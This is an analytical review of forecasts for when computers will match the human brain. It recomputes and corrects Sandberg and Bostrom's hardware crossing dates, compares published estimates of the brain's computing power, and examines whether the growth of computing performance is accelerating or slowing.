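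The rule is only approximate for budgets. Sandberg and Bostrom fitted separate lines to machines in different price classes and found that a tenfold improvement took from 4.3 to 7.1 years, with the cheapest machines improving fastest.

### The dates for ordinary computers

For ordinary commercial computers, Sandberg and Bostrom use this equation, in which MFLOPS are millions of FLOPS:

MFLOPS per dollar = 2.33 × 10^(0.88 × (t − 2007) ÷ 5.6)

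They put performance in 2007 at about 1 MIPS per dollar, which they convert to 2.33 MFLOPS. The decade time for MIPS per dollar, meaning the time it takes to grow tenfold, is 5.6 years. Because FLOPS grow more slowly than MIPS, they divide 5.6 by 0.88 to get a decade time of 6.36 years for FLOPS per dollar.

Suppose a project has $1 million and needs 10^18 FLOPS, their figure for a model of the brain's neurons and spikes.

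1. 10^18 FLOPS is 10^12 MFLOPS. Divided by a million dollars, that is 10^6 MFLOPS per dollar.
2. This is about 429,000 times the 2007 figure of 2.33, or 5.63 orders of magnitude more.
3. At 6.36 years each, 5.63 orders of magnitude take 35.8 years, so the crossing date is late 2042.

The same steps give 2023.8 for a coarser model that needs 10^15 FLOPS and 2068.3 for a more detailed one that needs 10^22. Sandberg and Bostrom print 2023, 2042 and 2068, so they seem to have dropped the fractions.

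The 0.88 is close to their best-fit exponent of 0.89. Using their more cautious 0.8 here would make the decade time 7 years and the three dates 2025, 2046 and 2074. The lowest target would be delayed by less than two years and the highest by about six, because a change in slope has a larger effect the further the line is extended.

Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formula for the waiting time that does use the exponent 0.8. For 10^18 FLOPS and $1 million, it gives late 2054, another eight years later. This formula converts the MIPS of the whole machine into FLOPS, while the equation above converts the MIPS that one dollar buys and then multiplies by the budget. Because the exponent is below one, converting the whole machine gives only about 63,000 times the FLOPS for a million times the MIPS. The per-dollar version seems more reasonable for a large machine built from many identical processors,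 since their speeds roughly add up.

### The dates for supercomputers

The equation for supercomputers is

MFLOPS per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((t − 2008) ÷ 3.7)

The 10.26 comes from a single machine, Roadrunner at Los Alamos National Laboratory. TOP500 (2008) ranked it first in the world, at 1,026 teraflops (1.026 × 10^15 FLOPS) with 122,400 processor cores, and Sandberg and Bostrom put its cost at about $100 million.

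Their supercomputer dates have the heading "$1 million", but they do not follow from the equation at that price. They match it for a machine that costs $100 million:

| Target (FLOPS) | Date printed under "$1 million" | Equation with $100 million | Equation with $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 2008 | 2008.0 | 2015.4 |
| 10^18 | 2019 | 2019.1 | 2026.5 |
| 10^22 | 2033 | 2033.9 | 2041.3 |

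The other five dates in the column, which run to 2111, also match a budget of $100 million to within a year. The mistake is clearest in the first row, where 10^15 FLOPS in 2008 is Roadrunner, which nobody could have bought for $1 million. Either the heading should be $100 million or every date should be 7.4 years later, because a hundredfold difference in budget equals twice the time the trend takes to improve tenfold.

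The mistake also affects the adjustment for larger budgets. Sandberg and Bostrom tell readers to subtract 11.1 years for a project with $1 billion. That is correct when starting from $1 million, but the printed dates are for $100 million, so the correct adjustment is 3.7 years. For 10^18 FLOPS, the supercomputer dates should be about 2026 with $1 million and 2015 with $1 billion, instead of 2019 and 2008. The ordinary-computer dates of 2042 and 2023 don't change, so the four dates span about 27 years instead of 34.

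Grace (2015), in a blog post on the price of human-level hardware, repeated the supercomputer dates with the $1 million label. She also projected when the hardware would cost no more than a human paid $100 an hour, starting from 2015 prices and assuming they fall tenfold every four years. For 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOPS she got 2027, 2043 and 2055. She considered these dates broadly in line with the roadmap, whose printed supercomputer dates are 2019, 2033 and 2044. The corrected dates, 2026, 2041 and 2052, are much closer to hers.

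A separate weakness is that Roadrunner alone sets the height of the line, whereas in a regression all the machines do. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, fitted exponential trends to the costs of 62 technologies and forecast from the fitted line, even when the latest cost was some way off it. They found that this gave more stable errors than shifting the line to pass through the latest point. Sandberg and Bostrom in effect shifted the line, and their latest point was the fastest computer in the world.

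A different machine would have given different dates. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2008), the slowest computer on the same list ran at 9.0 teraflops. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a machine of that class would cost around $10 million, or 0.9 MFLOPS per dollar, less than a tenth of Roadrunner's figure. A line through that point reaches every target about four years later. They warned that price-performance varied by at least a factor of ten at any one time.

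Their separate equation for the speed of this 500th-ranked machine has a unit error. It starts from 8.996 × 10^6 FLOPS in 2008, but 9.0 teraflops is 9.0 × 10^6 *MFLOPS*. With the right unit and their figure of tenfold growth every 3.92 years, the 500th machine reaches 10^18 FLOPS in late 2027. The equation as written gives 2051. Grace found that they also confused FLOPS and MFLOPS when converting from MIPS.

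### Why the supercomputer line was steeper

A supercomputer can become faster because its processors improve or because it has more of them. On a logarithmic scale, the slopes of these two trends add. Feitelson's *The Supercomputer Industry in Light of the Top500 Data* found that the number of microprocessors a machine needed to get onto the Top500 list doubled every three years. If each processor also doubles in speed every 18 months, the whole machine doubles in speed every 12 months. Between 1997 and 2003, the actual doubling time was 13.5 months for the 500th machine and 16.6 months for the 16th, so the time for a tenfold increase ranged from 3.7 to 4.6 years even within the list.

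*The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015), written by the people who compile the list, later confirmed this explanation with more data. Performance grew by a factor of 1.91 a year until 2008. In a sample of new machines without special processors, the number of processor chips grew by a factor of 1.29 a year and performance per chip by 1.45. The product, 1.87, accounts for nearly all the growth. After 2008 the number of chips grew by only 7% a year, and annual growth in the 500th machine's performance fell to a factor of 1.55, almost exactly 1.45 × 1.07.

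Extra processors cost money, which matters for the crossing dates. The Top500 list has no prices, so its decade time of 3.7 years measures only performance. Sandberg and Bostrom nevertheless used it as the decade time for performance per dollar, so they counted any growth in spending as technical progress.

More recent data show how large the difference can be. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated the performance and cost of the leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, a decade time of 2.5 years. But hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, so performance per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, a decade time of more than eight years. A forecaster who used the first figure for a project with a fixed budget would expect performance to grow tenfold in less than a third of the time it would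 actually take.

Spending on the older supercomputers probably rose more slowly. Pilz and colleagues say that government projects with slowly growing budgets historically shaped the Top500 list. Feitelson writes that clusters, large machines assembled from standard computers, were much cheaper than the machines they replaced. Some of the growth in processor numbers therefore reflected a gain in performance per dollar.

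Without that gain, and with constant chip prices, performance per dollar would have grown only as fast as performance per chip. That is a factor of 1.45 a year, or a decade time of 6.2 years. Starting from Roadrunner, a $1 million machine would then reach 10^18 FLOPS in about 2039, only a few years before the date for ordinary computers. The true decade time was probably between 3.7 and 6.2 years, which puts the supercomputer date for 10^18 FLOPS between 2026 and 2039.

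## Estimates of the brain's computing power

The target of 10^18 FLOPS in these examples is one of many estimates of the human brain's computing power. Others range from 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second. The estimates differ partly because of uncertainty about the brain and partly because researchers have been estimating different things.

Some estimates are of the computing power needed to run a model of a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom call such a model an emulation if it has all the relevant properties of the original, and a simulation if it has only some of them. Other estimates are of the computing power needed to perform the same tasks as a brain, by any means. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about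 a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain the memory.

A computer powerful enough to run a working emulation of the brain could also perform the brain's tasks, because the emulation would perform them. But the tasks may need far less computing power. A pocket calculator can multiply two numbers with very simple circuits, while an emulation of a person doing the same multiplication would have to track billions of neurons.

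### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec estimated what it takes to match the brain's performance. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, starts from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did similar work. About a million nerve fibres connect the retina to the brain, and each one signals edges or movement in a small patch of the image. The calculation goes as follows:

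1. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections take 100 million instructions.
2. The retina processes about ten images a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

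Moravec's estimate comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He thought that was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind efficient programs that imitate what a group of about a thousand neurons does as a whole.

In his 1998 commentary, Sandberg objected to the third step. He thought volumes were not comparable because the retina and the rest of the brain have different structures, so he compared numbers of neurons instead. The retina has about 10^8 neurons and the brain 10^11 to 10^12, a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by this ratio gives 10^6 to 10^7 MIPS, which is 10 to 100 times lower than Moravec's figure. Sandberg's ratio therefore implies that Moravec's estimate is too high, but he concluded that it might be 10 or 100 times too low.

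Sandberg also argued that the retina is atypical, which could support a higher estimate. The retina is flat, highly optimised and fairly uniform in structure. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems to be a dense three-dimensional network, which could have much more computing power.

Moravec replied that volume was a far better guide than the number of neurons. Evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one neuron twice the size, with the same energy and materials, so he expected it to maximise computation per unit of volume. He agreed that the retina was untypical, and said he would use another part of the brain if he had a convincing program to compare it with. He didn't know which way using the retina biased his estimate. Vision is so important, and the retina has to be so thin, that evolution may have packed an unusual amount of computation into it, which would make the estimate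 too high. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, so evolution may have found better designs there.

Moravec's point about volume is reasonable, since a large neuron with many synapses probably computes more than a small one. But it rests on a general argument about evolution, and using volume instead of neuron count changes the estimate by a factor of 10 to 100.

Moravec also checked his estimate against memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, so a computer with that much memory would run at about 100 million MIPS, the same as his estimate. This is weak support, because Moravec attributes the ratio to customers balancing speed against memory when they buy computers, and he mentions machines that depart from it, such as audio processors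 and time-lapse security cameras.

### Counting synapses and signals

The most common method is a multiplication:

operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × signals per second × operations per signal

Sandberg and Bostrom collected estimates of this kind, including those of Freitas, Kurzweil, Dix, Malickas and Bostrom himself.

| Estimate | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Signals per second | Operations per second |
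|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas (1996) | 10^10 | 1,000 | 10 | 10^14 |
| Dix (2005) | 10^10 | 10,000 | 100 | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 10^11 | 1,000 | 200 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Bostrom (1998) | 10^11 | 5,000 | 100 | 10^17 |
| Malickas (1996) | 10^11 | 100 to 10,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 10^15 to 10^18 |

Freitas counts bits, and Bostrom counts five bits for each signal, while the others count one operation per signal. The estimates span a factor of ten thousand because moderate disagreements about each input multiply together.

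Their list also gives Seitz's estimate as 2 × 10^12, which looks like a mistake. The figure equals 50 billion neurons times 40 firings a second and leaves out the synapses. Including Seitz's 20,000 synapses per neuron would raise it above 10^16.

Rounding can also affect the estimates. For his own estimate in 1998, Sandberg grouped the 30 billion neurons of the cortex into columns of about 100 and rounded the number of columns to 10^8. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links. At 100 signals per second and one instruction per signal, the total is 10^16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. The unrounded number of columns is 3 × 10^8, which would make the result nine times as high because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns.

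Neuroscientists now have better values for some of these inputs. Zanichelli and colleagues give 86 billion neurons and 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses. The most precise synapse count is for the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, which has about 164 trillion. Recordings from human brains typically show neurons firing only 0.5 to 4 times a second at rest, though some cortical neurons average 10 to 20 or more during tasks. Most of the older estimates assumed much higher rates. If Kurzweil had used 2 signals per second instead of 200, he would have got 2 × 10^14 calculations per second.

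The lower figure applies only if the computer does nothing at a synapse until a signal arrives. Most brain simulations recalculate every synapse at fixed intervals, perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 times a second. The computing power they need depends more on how often they update synapses than on how often neurons fire.

Ma and Guo (2025) also assume a high firing rate in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, which accounts for much of the size of their estimate. They count each pulse from a neuron as 1,000 to 10,000 floating-point operations, roughly one for each synapse whose input the neuron adds up. Multiplying by 86 billion neurons and by 1,000 to 2,000 pulses per second per neuron gives 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOPS.

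But a neuron could produce 1,000 to 2,000 pulses per second only if it always fired again as soon as it recovered from the last pulse. At an average of one pulse per second, the same calculation gives about 10^14 to 10^15 FLOPS. Ma and Guo describe their result as the brain's maximum computing power, so it is not a good target for a computer that only has to do what the brain normally does.

### Choosing how much detail to simulate

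For each of their levels of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of items in the model by the operations needed to update one item and by the number of updates per second. These are some of their results:

| What the model tracks | Items | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 100 | 10^15 |
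| Individual neurons and their pulses | 10^15 connections | 10 | 1,000 | 10^18 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10^15 compartments | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10^18 concentrations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^25 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10^21 quantities | 1,000 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 1,000 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

A compartment is a piece of a neuron small enough for the model to treat its voltage as uniform. The totals leave out the simulated body and surroundings that an emulation would also need. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a convincing environment to take several hundred teraflops, a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to emulate the brain.

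Two of the totals are doubtful. In the second row, the inputs multiply to 10^19, not 10^18. Sandberg and Bostrom use 10^18 as the target for their 2042 date, and correcting it would add one decade time. In the third row, they say that simulating a compartment for a millisecond takes 1,000 operations. There are 1,000 milliseconds in a second, so the total should be 10^21, but they multiplied by 10,000 updates. Elsewhere they give 1.2 × 10^18 FLOPS for a similar model with just as many compartments. That figure is probably 1,000 times too low, because it seems to count the operations for a millisecond as the operations for a second.

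These errors are small compared with the differences between levels. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, the participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop considered 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOPS the most plausible requirements, and even these span seven orders of magnitude. A few researchers have looked for computation at much finer scales than neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom's list includes an estimate of 10^28 FLOPS from Tuszynski, who counted the states of microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, and assumed that they switch every nanosecond.

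Researchers can choose between the levels by experiment, building models of the same brain at several levels and seeing how much detail they can leave out before its behaviour changes. The fruit fly provides some early evidence. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 model by Shiu and colleagues with more than 127,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses, taken from a map of a real fly's brain. Each model neuron only adds up its inputs, gradually loses the charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. Shiu and colleagues fitted just one number, the overall strength of the synapses, and the model was still right in 91% of 164 experimental predictions.

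This suggests that a fairly coarse model can capture much of what a brain does. However, the tests mainly covered the feeding and grooming circuits, which biologists already understood well, and the model left out neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond. An emulation of a human brain would also need to learn, which may depend on finer details.

Modeling each neuron may also require less detail than Sandberg and Bostrom assumed. Their 10^15 compartments come to 10,000 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues think two to five are enough in many situations, but that very detailed models could need hundreds or more.

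### Estimates from actual simulations

Zanichelli and colleagues made new estimates for two kinds of model. The simpler one uses neurons like those in the fruit fly model. The other divides each neuron into five compartments, simulates the currents through its membrane, and includes synapses that temporarily strengthen or weaken with use. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website for their report, gives about 10^19 FLOPS for a human-scale simulation and 5 × 10^15 to 10^16 FLOPS for a mouse.

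The estimate of 10^19 FLOPS for the human brain is plausible for a simulation that updates every synapse once per 0.1 milliseconds. With 10^14 synapses, it allows ten operations per update. A program that calculates only when signals arrive could reduce the requirement by a few orders of magnitude. The reduction is smaller in networks where many neurons fire at once, because the program then has to manage a huge number of events.

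Zanichelli and colleagues nevertheless call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". Neither of their models gives an upper limit, because both leave out neuromodulators, non-neuronal cells and lasting changes in synapses. A brain simulated this way could not form new memories.

They also describe two large simulations that show how much computing power such models take in practice. One modelled the human cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, on Japan's K computer, which was capable of 11.3 petaflops. The model had 68 billion neurons but only 5.4 trillion synapses, and ran 578 times slower than real time. Even if the program could use a larger machine as efficiently, running it in real time would take about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOPS. A whole brain has at least 18 times as many synapses, so simulating one the same way could easily take more than 10^20 FLOPS.

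The other simulation covered the whole brain, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on a cluster with about 14,000 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Its wiring came from brain scans that cannot show individual synapses, so it mainly tested whether computers could handle a network of that size.

### How much is enough for the brain's tasks

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, looked at performance instead of emulation. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts. He considered four methods:

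- The mechanistic method estimates the cost of modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance on tasks.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate and scales up, as Moravec did with the retina.
- The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper bound.
- The communication method uses the amount of information that moves around the brain. Carlsmith discussed this one only briefly and did not check the estimates.

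Joe Carlsmith gave most weight to the mechanistic method, and found it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS is enough to match the human brain. If each of 10^14 synapses received one signal every ten seconds, and each signal took one operation, they would need 10^13 FLOPS, the bottom of this range. At one signal a second and 100 operations per signal, they would need 10^16.

Carlsmith uses "enough" to mean that a computer with this speed could do the brain's tasks if it had the right software, which may be very hard to create. He does not mean that this speed is the minimum, since the most efficient program for a task need not work like a brain and might run on a slower computer. He also assumes that the computer has all the memory and internal connections it needs, so not every machine with this speed would be enough.

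Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOPS is enough to match the brain's performance, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been more sympathetic than others to low estimates. His best guess is still a better target for matching performance than Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^18 FLOPS, because their estimate was for reproducing a particular brain.

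Carlsmith was more cautious about the functional method, because nobody knows how much computing it takes to reproduce everything the retina does, and the rest of the brain may work differently. Some recent models of retinal neurons, based on deep neural networks, point to higher figures than Moravec's, although Carlsmith considered them weak evidence. Eric Drexler used a similar approach in 2018, but compared several narrow AI systems with the parts of the brain that do comparable work. AI Impacts reports that he put the brain's basic functional capacity below 10^15 FLOPS.

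The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information uses a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Converting this into FLOPS requires an assumption about how many bits an operation erases. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that the brain's tasks need more computing power than the limits this method gives, but did not consider the argument conclusive. For example, a digital computer may need many operations to imitate a single physical event in a neuron.

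Ma and Guo use the same principle to defend their highest estimate, 6.24 × 10^18 FLOPS. If each operation erases 128 bits, the brain would need at least 2.37 watts, slightly less than the roughly 3 watts it uses for computing and communication. But this shows only that the estimate doesn't break the laws of physics, which would also be true of any lower estimate.

The way they reached this figure is a bigger problem. They started from an estimate that the brain can store 7.5 billion gigabytes and assumed that it goes through all of this every 50 milliseconds. The storage estimate assumes that neurons can distinguish times 5 × 10^-44 seconds apart, the Planck time, which Ma and Guo treat as the physical limit. Yet they suggest that the real resolution of neurons may be between an attosecond and a picosecond (10^-18 to 10^-12 seconds), which is at least 25 orders of magnitude coarser. Their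 lower range, based on counting pulses, is easier to defend.

### Measuring communication instead of arithmetic

Large computers often spend more time moving data between their processors and memory than calculating. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore compares brains and computers by traversed edges per second (TEPS), the score used in Graph500, a test for supercomputers. The computer builds a large random network of points and links, starts at one point, and works outwards until it has followed every link. Its score is the number of links it follows per second.

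AI Impacts estimated the brain's computing power in traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a computer follows links between points in a graph. Nobody can run this benchmark on a brain, so AI Impacts treated neurons as points, synapses as links, and each signal across a synapse as following one link. Multiplying 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by an average of 0.1 to 2 signals per second at each synapse gives 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

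This measure avoids the question of how many operations a signal equals, which nobody can answer with confidence. The brain also seems to devote substantial resources to communication. AI Impacts estimated that at least 10% of the brain's energy goes on sending signals along nerve fibres. It considered TEPS a relatively independent check on the older estimates, but the calculation uses the same synapse counts and firing rates as many of them, so an error in those figures would affect both.

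The comparison also ignores communication within neurons, and a signal may carry more information than a step in the test, since its exact timing can matter. The largest Graph500 networks had about 2 × 10^12 points with 32 links each, while the brain has about 10^11 neurons with several thousand links each. AI Impacts expected this difference in structure to matter little, because the time the test takes depends mostly on the total number of links. It also thought a brain might be somewhat easier to handle than a random network if more of its connections are local.

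Among the few computers with both kinds of score, AI Impacts found about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOPS. At that ratio, the brain's TEPS correspond to about 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 FLOPS, which is higher than most of Carlsmith's range. But the conversion assumes that the brain has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as a supercomputer, so it is probably better to keep the target in TEPS and compare it with a series of Graph500 scores.

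Memory can also limit a simulation. According to Carlsmith, neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its synapses. He didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step. The human-scale models of Zanichelli and colleagues need 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes.

"AI and Memory Wall" reports that the peak FLOPS of hardware have tripled every two years over the past two decades, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and bandwidth between chips by 1.4 every two years. Over 20 years, these rates amount to factors of about 59,000, 110 and 29. Computers can therefore reach the estimated FLOPS of the brain long before they can move data fast enough to simulate it in real time.

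## Whether the trend stays a straight line

All the crossing dates so far assume that computers will keep improving by the same percentage every year. They will reach the target sooner than a straight line predicts if growth is speeding up, and later or not at all if it is slowing down. Researchers have found evidence of both, partly because they looked at different periods and kinds of chip.

### The case for acceleration

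Moravec reported that the doubling time fell from two years in the postwar period to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s, which corresponds to growth of 41%, 59% and 100% a year. His chart also shows a thousandfold improvement between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold improvement in the next 40 years. Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, likewise thought the doubling time might have shrunk to 12 months, which would mean a thousandfold improvement every ten years. According to AI Impacts, Nordhaus found growth of 55% a year since 1940 but around 80% a year since 1980, though much of his data came from Moravec.

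The 12-month figure is the weakest of these because it rests on only a few years of data. Over three years, speed rises fourfold if it doubles every 18 months and eightfold if it doubles every 12. A twofold error in converting between benchmarks can therefore make an 18-month doubling time look like a 12-month one, and Moravec's benchmarks agreed only to within a factor of two.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, had a much longer record to work with. They took six series from Koh and Magee on data storage, data transmission and calculation, five of which begin in the nineteenth century, and kept only the machines that beat every earlier one. They then fitted this curve:

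log y = log(1 + λ(α + βt)) ÷ λ

As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes the straight line α + βt. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year. Nagy and colleagues found a negative and statistically significant λ in all six series, so they rejected constant percentage growth.

A doubling time that shrinks steadily must eventually reach zero, and the curve then goes to infinity. Real machines cannot have infinite performance, so the curve has to fail before then. Nagy and colleagues estimated when each series would reach infinity, but found the uncertainties far too large for the dates to be meaningful.

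They also tried Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and a pair of straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the two lines did slightly better than the double exponential in five of the six series, but the differences were too small to show which fits better.

The good fit of the two lines considerably weakens the case for acceleration. It suggests that growth may have sped up only once, in a structural break, which is a lasting change in the growth rate. The obvious candidate in computing is the shift from mechanical calculators to electronic computers, which began around 1940. When Sandberg and Bostrom plotted Nordhaus's data, they saw almost no improvement in price-performance before then and a tenfold improvement every 5.6 years afterwards. A single straight line would fit that history badly even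 if growth had been constant since the war.

Nagy and colleagues did not interpret their breakpoints as technological revolutions. They also warned that a forecaster who allows one break has no reason to rule out another, and that a curve's fit to past data is an unreliable guide to how well it predicts.

The choice of curve greatly affects forecasts even a few years ahead. The forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* projects about a tenfold improvement in price-performance from 2023 to 2030 on an exponential trend, and something closer to a thousandfold on its version of Kurzweil's curve. The second figure looks too high even for that curve. The post puts the curve's doubling time in 2023 at 0.93 years, which would produce a 180-fold improvement in seven years if it stayed constant. A thousandfold improvement would require an average doubling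 time of 0.7 years. The post fits the curve by eye and warns that its numbers are rough. Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips has doubled only every 1.7 years since 2023.

### Slower growth on SPEC

Ordinary processors have clearly slowed down. On The Shape of Code, Derek Jones fitted a separate line to the scores on each version of SPEC's integer test. The table combines his growth rates with the average clock frequency and number of cores of the machines in each version, as Wang and colleagues calculated them. (Clock frequency is the number of basic steps a processor takes per second.)

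| SPEC version | Annual growth | Decade time (years) | Average clock frequency (MHz) | Average number of cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 26.2% | 9.9 | – | – |
| 1995 | 25.9% | 10.0 | 319 | 1.0 |
| 2000 | 14.2% | 17.3 | 2,220 | 2.4 |
| 2006 | 13.9% | 17.7 | 2,519 | 8.3 |
| 2017 | 10.5% | 23.1 | 2,571 | 16.5 |

Jones concludes that the average desktop computer became ten times faster in the ten years after 1992, and that the next tenfold increase took twenty years. SPEC (2026) released a new version of the suite in May 2026, so anyone continuing the series will have to link another set of scores to the old ones.

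Estimates of growth before the slowdown differ. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) also used SPEC scores, and found growth of more than 50% a year until about 2004, twice Jones's rate for the 1990s, and slower growth afterward. The two series probably differ in which machines they include and how they convert between SPEC versions. If the higher figure is right, the slowdown was sharper than it appears in Jones's table.

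### The end of Dennard scaling

For decades, engineers could make transistors smaller and faster without making the chip hotter. This is known as Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. The computer architect John Hennessy (2020) gives the underlying formula, in which power equals frequency times capacitance times the square of the voltage. Capacitance measures how much charge a transistor needs to switch at a given voltage.

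Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by a factor of 1.4.

1. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area.
2. Each can switch 1.4 times as often.
3. Capacitance and voltage both fall by a factor of 1.4, so each switch uses 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.7, times less energy.

The power used in that area changes by a factor of 2 × 1.4 ÷ 2.7, or about 1. The chip does 2.8 times as many switches per second and produces about the same amount of heat.

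This works only if the voltage keeps falling. At a constant voltage, the same shrinkage cuts the energy per switch by a factor of only 1.4 and doubles the heat from every square millimetre. Engineers had trouble getting the voltage below about one volt, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). The insulating layer inside each transistor had also become so thin that current leaked through it, which becomes a serious problem when the layer is fewer than seven atoms thick.

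Chip makers responded by holding clock frequency down. In the table, average frequency rises sevenfold between the 1995 and 2000 versions of SPEC but only 16% between the 2000 and 2017 versions. Jones dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2007, but growth had already fallen to 14.2% on the 2000 version, most of whose results predate 2007. Either scaling began to break down earlier or something else contributed to the slowdown. The National Research Council's date of about 2004 fits the scores better.

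Transistors kept shrinking after that, and manufacturers used the extra ones to add cores to each chip. More cores speed up only the work that a program can divide among them, a limit known as Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, 16 cores make the program 6.4 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Hennessy's slides cite this law as the reason the "easy" gains from extra cores also ended.

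Amdahl's law limits a brain simulation less than a typical desktop program. Billions of neurons work at the same time, so a simulation can divide most of its calculations among many processors, although the processors have to exchange signals. SPEC's speed scores therefore probably exaggerate how much progress toward matching a brain has slowed.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's article *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* noted that clock frequency had left its exponential trend in 2004 but computing per dollar had not. Later data suggest slower growth in computing per dollar. In *2019 recent trends in Geekbench score per CPU price*, Bergal divided processors' scores on the Geekbench test, which included all cores, by their inflation-adjusted prices. To follow the best deals while limiting errors, Bergal used each year's 95th percentile, the value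 that only 5% of processors beat. It rose by about 16% a year from 2006 to 2020. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes nearly 16 years, almost three times the 5.6 years Sandberg and Bostrom found for MIPS per dollar, although the two benchmarks measure different things.

Bergal also found that a linear trend, in which performance per dollar rises by the same *amount* each year, fit the data about as well as an exponential one. Growth of 16% a year for 14 years multiplies performance by eight, and the two trends look similar over so small a range. But the next tenfold improvement would take about 16 years on the exponential trend and 144 years on a linear trend with the same start and end points. Bergal chose the exponential because such trends have been much more common in the history of computing hardware. This is a sensible reason, but it relies on the older record, and that pattern may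 no longer hold.

### A curve that keeps slowing

Wang and colleagues built the slowdown into their model. They fitted a curve to SPEC's integer speed scores, after converting them all to one scale, and got

ln(y) = 2.69 × t^0.25 − 9.14

where ln is the natural logarithm, y is the score and t is the number of months since August 1995. With an exponent of 1, this would be the usual straight line on a logarithmic scale. With an exponent of 0.25, growth slows continually. Wang and colleagues calculated that the average score took 17 months to double in the late 1990s and 66 months in the period up to October 2020, and that the next doubling would take 78 months, until April 2027.

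The effect on a long projection is large. To find when the score reaches a thousand times its October 2020 level:

1. October 2020 is month 302, and 302^0.25 is 4.17.
2. A thousandfold rise adds 6.91 to ln(y). Dividing this by 2.69 gives 2.57, so t^0.25 has to rise to 6.74.
3. Raising 6.74 to the fourth power gives about 2,060 months, or 172 years after August 1995.

This gives a date of about 2167. If benchmark scores grew at a constant 26% a year, the rate on the early SPEC versions, the same thousandfold rise would take until about 2050. At 10.5% a year, it would take until about 2090.

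The printed coefficients are rounded, so the projected date of 2167 is less exact than it looks. They give 82 months for the next doubling instead of 78. An exponent of 0.2545, which also rounds to 0.25, gives 78 months and moves the date to about 2155.

The projections of 2090 and 2167 start from almost the same growth rate. In October 2020 the curve was rising by about 12% a year, slightly faster than the 10.5% of Jones's straight line. But the curve's growth rate falls to about 4% by 2100, while the straight line's stays at 10.5%. The 77-year gap therefore comes almost entirely from assumptions about growth long after the data end.

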